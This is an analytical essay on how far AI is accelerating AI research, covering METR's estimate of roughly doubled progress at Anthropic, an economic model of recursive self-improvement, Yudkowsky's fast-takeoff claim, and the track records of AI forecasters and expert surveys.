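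Even an accurate measure of Claude's share of the work would not determine the speed-up. If Claude did 26% of the work in no time and changed nothing else, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or lower, because people have to supervise the work it leads.

The same problem affects figures about code. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that each engineer was merging about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code had become the bottleneck. If review used to take a fifth of the combined time for writing and reviewing code, instant coding alone would make the combined work at most five times as fast.

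Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. He guessed that the steep rise after July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Researchers presumably spend this much because they find the agents useful, but the chart doesn't show how much more research they get done.

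### The speed-up of research

Public data showed little sign of a speed-up in 2026. In the spring, Todd thought it was too early to tell (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Mythos looked like a jump, but it was a single model, and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the jump. Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat (*Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, September 2026). The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, also stayed close to its trend. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the best score was 167, 17 points above GPT-5's score thirteen months earlier. The trend since 2024 had been about 14 or 15 points a year.

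Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still directed it and chose the research priorities.

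Anthropic's own estimate was more cautious than Amodei's statement. Five days after publishing its automation index, the company released Claude Opus 5.5. The system card released with it, a technical report on the model, found no sustained twofold acceleration. The card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

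The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out in November. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining test scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about fifteen employees. The table compares METR's main results with what Anthropic's staff reported about themselves.

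| Comparison | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Scores of Anthropic's models after October 2025, against the earlier trend | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across different ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity with the best internal model | about 12 times |

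The unreleased models help explain why outsiders had seen so little. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could see one step up at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but that this reading fails once the internal models are included. But METR's finding doesn't directly contradict Naam, because he was looking at OpenAI.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI assistance multiplies the pace by about 1.7.

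This is far below the twelvefold productivity gain that employees reported, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The employees may be overestimating, as the developers in the 2025 trial did. But both figures could be right if computing power for experiments limits research. If labour and computing power contribute equally at the start and have an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, twelve times as much labour produces only 1.8 times as much research. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but it said it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more data.

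Other researchers can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but without them the public case rests mainly on test scores.

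The scores come from well-specified tasks, which often have clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the doubling extends to messier work. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, published in June, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had dismissed Anthropic's earlier figures as showing only faster coding, "entirely under human control". METR's assessment partly answers his objection because it measured how quickly the models improved, not how quickly people wrote code. It also supports his point about control, since staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance rather than autonomous work.

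### Whether the gains compound

A twofold speed-up might be the start of an accelerating process, or it might not increase any further. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists ask whether the feedback is strong enough to be self-sustaining, meaning that AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in the number of researchers, computing power or other outside inputs.

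They break the loop into three steps. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if

r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

where all the gains are logarithmic and r is the returns parameter. The simplest models assume that the last two terms multiply to 1. Cunningham and his colleagues try to estimate them.

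They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They use Epoch's data on computing power and ability to estimate that the last term is 6.5, which means doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. So the loop sustains itself if one extra point raises research effort by more than about 15%.

Nobody has measured that gain well, so the economists made a rough calculation. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI gave no speedup then and now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, the gain is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The economists think four is very likely too high, so the true gain would be even smaller.

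The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. It works like the multiplication factor k. A 1% improvement in algorithms leads to another 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, with the gains shrinking toward zero. If people and hardware keep growing as before, and we count only the feedback through better algorithms, a loop of this strength speeds up algorithmic progress until it is 1/(1 − 0.56), or 2.3, times as fast, and then the pace stops rising. A loop well below the threshold could therefore produce about the doubling that METR found, so the doubling doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

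The estimate is fragile, however. The economists mention another study in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when all kinds of improvement are counted. Using that figure with the same growth in research inputs raises r to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to under 8%, below the observed 9%. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

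The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became more useful with each generation. Anthropic's staff told METR that their productivity gain with the newest internal model was twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that were accurate, and r is 1, the loop would have been above the threshold during those months unless the newer model scored at least 4.5 points higher. But the speed-ups that staff report are six times the measured one, so they are weak evidence.

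Two of the economists, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper therefore concludes only that the loop does not seem self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger.

Crossing the threshold might also produce only a growth spurt. Suppose training an AI has two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one. Even if they reduce that process's computing use to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare autonomous agents to robots that help pick apples but reach only the low-hanging ones. The spurt can continue if new models keep reaching higher branches, so a burst of early discoveries doesn't show how long the progress will last.

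Fixed hardware may be another limit. The economists cite research that found that algorithms for the early stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest systems, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new algorithms mostly help larger training runs, an AI that improves its software without getting more computing power will soon gain little from its discoveries. A hard takeoff could run into this limit because it would leave no time to build data centres.

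Finally, the loop could accelerate without much effect elsewhere. It needs only the narrow skills that help with AI research, such as optimising code, where a computer can quickly check the result. Systems could improve rapidly at these but slowly at work that is harder to check. Anthropic's test scores would then show the acceleration before it affected the economy, if it ever did, and Christiano's criterion based on world output would not capture it.

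### Testing the 2008 claim

METR's time horizons provide a first test of Yudkowsky's claim about weeks and centuries. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in March 2026. AI thus went from tasks that take a programmer a few minutes to tasks that take days. The horizon doubled fairly steadily, about every four months.

Some people think this refutes the claim. The economist Noah Smith argues on his blog, Noahpinion, that artificial general intelligence, by whatever name, "is certainly here", yet the world remains much the same. If he is right and takeoff starts at roughly human-level ability, it has already lasted more than a week. The antiprediction could then be right only if takeoff lasts over a century, which hardly anyone on either side expects.

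A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that he was describing an AI that improves itself, and that he allowed that people might take years to bring an AI to that point. According to Anthropic's index, Claude did none of the company's research fully autonomously in August 2026. On this reading, the years since GPT-4 belong to the period before takeoff.

The reply is correct about what Yudkowsky meant, so the claim has not yet failed. But much of the improvement from human level to far beyond it could happen before AI does all the research, and the antiprediction would not apply to that part. Anyone estimating how much warning there will be has to count that period too. METR's finding also suggests that AI research can speed up substantially while people still do much of it, as Christiano expected.

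The measurements also bear on Yudkowsky's reason for the claim, that nothing is special about the human timescale. So far that timescale has mattered a great deal, because progress has had to wait for people, experiments and training runs. Anthropic's three newest internal models finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October, so even a developer working at twice its old pace took a month or more between models. To take off in less than a week, an AI would have to improve without a new training run of that length, or make the runs far shorter.

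*Foom & Doom 1* avoids this difficulty in its defense of a sudden takeoff. It argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and offers the human brain as proof that such a core can exist. Once somebody found it, a far more capable and efficient kind of AI would suddenly emerge. If so, the pace of progress with today's systems, including METR's doubling, is not evidence for or against a sudden takeoff. The case for one has to rest on the comparison with the brain, as it largely did in 2008.

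## Forecast records and expert surveys

We can't determine how fast a takeoff would be by measuring today's systems, but people have been forecasting AI for decades, and some of the dates they predicted have passed. If confidence about the timing of AI is unjustified, confident forecasters should often have been wrong.

In a comment at Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky wrote that timelines are the hardest part of the subject to forecast. He would answer a request for a specific year by saying that he didn't know and that "nobody else has good knowledge either". His example was Fermi, who by Yudkowsky's account said net energy from nuclear power was fifty years away, two years before overseeing the first working reactor. The story shows that an expert can be badly wrong, but measuring how often this happens requires a set of forecasts that weren't chosen for their results.

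### Yudkowsky's own dates

Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk special weight, citing examples that include early forecasts in which he named specific years. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Both forecasts were too early, and even the fifteen-year range in the second was too narrow.

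Garfinkel's other examples are harder to score. He thought Yudkowsky had been far too confident in 2008 that a few people with little computing power could abruptly transform the world, but that prediction has no deadline. He also criticised several of Yudkowsky's arguments about why AI is dangerous, but other researchers still defend those arguments.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said a complete survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky. One defender objected that Yudkowsky had disowned his writing from those years and that the 2001 text describes its dates as "only a guess". Another commenter replied that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from a person's record.

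Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that a mixed record comes with working on new questions. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought people should use his views to decide which ideas to take seriously and discount his exact probabilities. This may be good advice for choosing what to study, but it doesn't help someone who needs a probability that AI will arrive by a certain date.

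Garfinkel later wrote that he should have explained how he found the examples and argued more for his conclusion about how far to trust Yudkowsky. He still thought the examples suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. Hand-picked failures can't show how often Yudkowsky was wrong, but the two failed dates are consistent with his later view that nobody, including himself, can predict the year.

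### Scoring the 2008 debate

In 2023 a blogger known as 1a3orn tried to avoid cherry-picking by scoring predictions from a single document, the collected debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. 1a3orn looked for predictions on which strong evidence had since emerged, and asked whose view would have left a believer less surprised by that evidence.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict |
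|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, Lenat's hand-built store of knowledge, promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first? | AI | Brain emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI carry over to others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| What matters most for progress? | Algorithms | Hardware and content | Hanson |
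| Does AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Much less than Hanson thinks | Yes | Unclear |
| Will progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Depends on the reading |

1a3orn gave particular weight to hardware. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Since 2012, however, progress has depended on enormous increases in computing power. 1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, though a reader who weighed the questions differently could find the two about even or Hanson far ahead.

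Commenters disputed even the verdicts that 1a3orn considered straightforward. One thought Yudkowsky was right on the question about sharing, because developers mostly train each new system without reusing the last one. Others pointed out that researchers can merge two neural networks by averaging their internal numbers, but this generally works only if the networks share their early training. On hardware, a commenter suggested that people in 2008 would have gained more from today's research papers than from today's chips, though this can't be tested.

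A similar argument took place a year earlier in the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), which criticised Yudkowsky for implying that he forecasts well without a record to show it. Zack Davis quoted Hanson's prediction that AI would be able to use Cyc well before it could use ordinary human writing. Language models learned to use ordinary writing first. Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture.

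In the same discussion, Christiano thought Yudkowsky had been unusually right about general methods beating specialised engineering. But he thought nine people taking over the world with AI looked even less plausible than it had in 2008, since AI projects now cost billions. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that small teams had recently led the field and probably would again. Ten months later Davis counted almost 300 names on GPT-4's contributor list, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view.

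Christiano was much more critical of Hanson's forecasts of the arrival date. Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability in twenty years, and extrapolated from their answers. Melanie Mitchell, who studies reasoning by analogy, had answered 5%, which implies a total of 400 years at a steady pace. In 2022 Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell used in her research, and it got nine right. This result casts doubt on a steady pace, though the puzzles test only part of analogical reasoning. Hanson's method made AI look distant, the opposite of the impression Yudkowsky's early guesses had given.

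Davis warned that none of this amounts to a forecasting record. Once people know what happened, they can explain why their view made it unsurprising about as easily as they first defended the view. If the two men had attached probabilities and deadlines to their claims, there would be much less to argue about. The scored claims mainly concern locality, and none is about how long takeoff lasts. The verdict on hardware has some indirect relevance, because an AI that needs many more chips may have to wait for them.

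### What forecasters expect now

More recent forecasters have stated their probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events). The institute collected the answers in April and May and published them in June.

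The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. A system that fell short in even one of these occupations would not qualify. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

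Headlines about "AGI by 2050" omit the condition. Multiplying the medians gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

Even the conditional range is wide, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the spread in the panel's forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between experts. If the spread is measured as variance, a typical expert's own range is only about 70% as wide as the panel's, so relying on one expert's forecast leaves out much of the uncertainty.

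The table compares the institute's medians with figures from two other sources. AI Impacts surveys people who publish AI research, and Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts. The Metaculus figures come from its list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026.

| Source | What has to exist | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI as defined above, if before 2100 | 2050 |
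| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, answers from December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes several language and reasoning tests and learns a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | A system that passes harder tests and can also direct a robot to assemble a model car | October 2032 |

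The dates span more than twenty years, partly because the questions differ. Small changes in wording can matter even more than the choice of forecaster. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047. Researchers asked when machines could take over every occupation gave a combined forecast of 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. This 69-year gap suggests that the researchers did not have settled views about the date.

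The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts a narrower milestone, the *Automated Coder*. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach that point long before AI met the institute's definition. In its August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group moved its dates slightly earlier and said it felt somewhat more confident after improving its model.

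Survey reports can also misrepresent the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's first report included a question about what share of the panel would later choose each of three scenarios for 2030. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose "rapid progress" might still be certain that progress will be moderate and that 30% of the panel will misjudge it. Commenters under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out the confusion between expected shares and probabilities, and the institute revised the report. The 2026 question about AGI also depends on what most panelists will agree on, so people could forecast the technology correctly and still misjudge their colleagues.

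The panel's later surveys covered other subjects, including catastrophes and cybercrime (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*) and health and wealth (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*).

### How recent forecasts have fared

Respondents to AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2060. That date moved to about 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the December 2024 survey. If each group had used all the evidence well, the next group should have been about as likely to choose a later date as an earlier one. A single large shift can come from surprising news, but repeated shifts in one direction suggest that respondents were slow to adjust.

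In May 2022, DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could hold a conversation and play video games. In a comment on Jotto999's post, one forecaster recalled that the Metaculus community's median for weakly general AI had been 2042 and his own had been 2034, and that he moved his to 2026 after the news. His main doubt had been whether anybody would bother to combine those skills in one system, so his forecast depended on what researchers chose to work on as well as on how hard the task was. The community's median has since moved both earlier and later, and the 2028 date is two years after his.

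In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, with 35 points out of 42. This result favours the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by almost four to one, but it doesn't prove the superforecasters wrong, because an event with a 2.3% chance can still happen.

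The 2026 panel forecast the longest software task, as measured by METR, that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. When the survey began on 20 April, the best published result was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the December forecast. However, METR had evaluated the model in March, so part of what the panel missed was a result that METR had not yet published.

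The same experts expected AI to reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success in 2030, while the superforecasters expected it in 2028. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it would grow from Mythos Preview's result to eight hours in less than six months. A forecast of 2030 therefore assumes that progress will slow dramatically or that METR's tests will not detect it. Either could happen, but people who expect the trend to break should be able to explain why. The institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

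Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel slightly raised its forecast of AI's impact by 2040, rated on a ten-level scale where electricity is at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Experts who answered both times raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people changed their forecasts little, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a level.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it to a lesser degree. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, found that his own projections for 2026 had also been too slow. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggested reading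 their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

By contrast, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a collection of famous predictions, had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and marked four as missed, all because the event did not happen in time. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, and bold claims about the near future attract attention, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general.

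The two records also conflict less than they seem to. One of the four misses is Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025. Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026, so he was wrong about the date but roughly right about the direction for his own company, which fits Todd's rule for company leaders. The 80% figure doesn't cover code written elsewhere.

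*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, erred in the same way. It described month by month how AI might become vastly superhuman by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later graded its predictions for 2025 and found that the quantities they could measure had progressed at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event two years away in the scenario would take about three. This error is small compared with the eighteen-year shift in AI Impacts' combined forecast, but it matters a great deal to someone planning around a particular year.

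Recent forecast ranges seem to have been too narrow, and most of the surprises in benchmark forecasts came earlier than people expected. This does not mean that AI always arrives ahead of schedule. Yudkowsky's forecasts from 1999 and 2001 were too early, as was Moravec's date of about 2010, on Yudkowsky's reading of it. Someone who responded to those failures by pushing every date later would have done badly after 2022.

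### Forecasts of takeoff duration

Researchers have surveyed people about when human-level AI will arrive far more often than about how long takeoff will last. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers and others interested in the subject how long it would take to get from human-level machines to ones that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. That leaves a 65% chance of a takeoff lasting between two and thirty years, which is well inside the range that Yudkowsky's antiprediction excludes.

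This doesn't refute him, because he would expect survey respondents to favour familiar lengths of time. Their answers would count against him only if they had reasons for them, such as the delays for training and experiments in the mathematical models.

People who work on AI risk disagree about how opinion has shifted since. Garfinkel wrote in 2022 that many had moved away from expecting a sudden takeoff. A critic replied that there was no such consensus, and that almost nobody he knew expected AI to take twenty years or more to go from slightly below human ability to far above it. He thought the usual arguments about risk applied to any takeoff lasting between a week and ten years, and that the difference between a week and a year mattered little to them. That range covers both Yudkowsky's scenario and much of Christiano's.

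Newer surveys cover the mechanism of takeoff. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its fourth survey wave around the possibility that using AI in AI research will set off an explosion in capabilities. In METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate if AI systems achieved various results on tests of research ability. These conditional questions can reveal which observations would change people's minds, but eighteen people are too few to establish what experts in the field think.

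In September 2026 more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, published a joint paper on the pace of AI. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Pachocki and Clark hold senior positions at companies that could build such AI. The forecast concerns when AI will be able to do this research, and how long it would then take to reach vastly superhuman AI is a separate question.

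### Few resolved questions, none about takeoff

Forecasters have shown skill mainly over short periods. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The panel's median date for AGI is 24 years away, about 29 times as far as 300 days. AI programs took first, second and fifth place in a Metaculus tournament that ended in September 2026, but its questions also resolved within months. Neither people nor programs have had time to build a record on questions about the 2050s.

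The resolved questions are also few and closely related. Most concern tests in mathematics, coding or reasoning during the same few years, and the reasoning models that appeared in late 2024 improved results on all of them. Ten forecasts that failed because people didn't foresee one invention are much weaker evidence of general overconfidence than ten that failed for separate reasons. Forecasters can also underestimate progress on tests without underestimating progress towards AGI, if the tests don't measure the remaining obstacles.

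No forecast of takeoff duration has resolved, because there is no agreement that a takeoff has begun. Even a completed takeoff would provide only one case. If someone had given a 10% chance to a takeoff of under a week and it lasted five years, the result would be consistent with their forecast, but also with a forecast of 1%. Scoring people on takeoff speed therefore requires questions that resolve during a takeoff, such as how much time passes between one doubling of a developer's research pace and the next.
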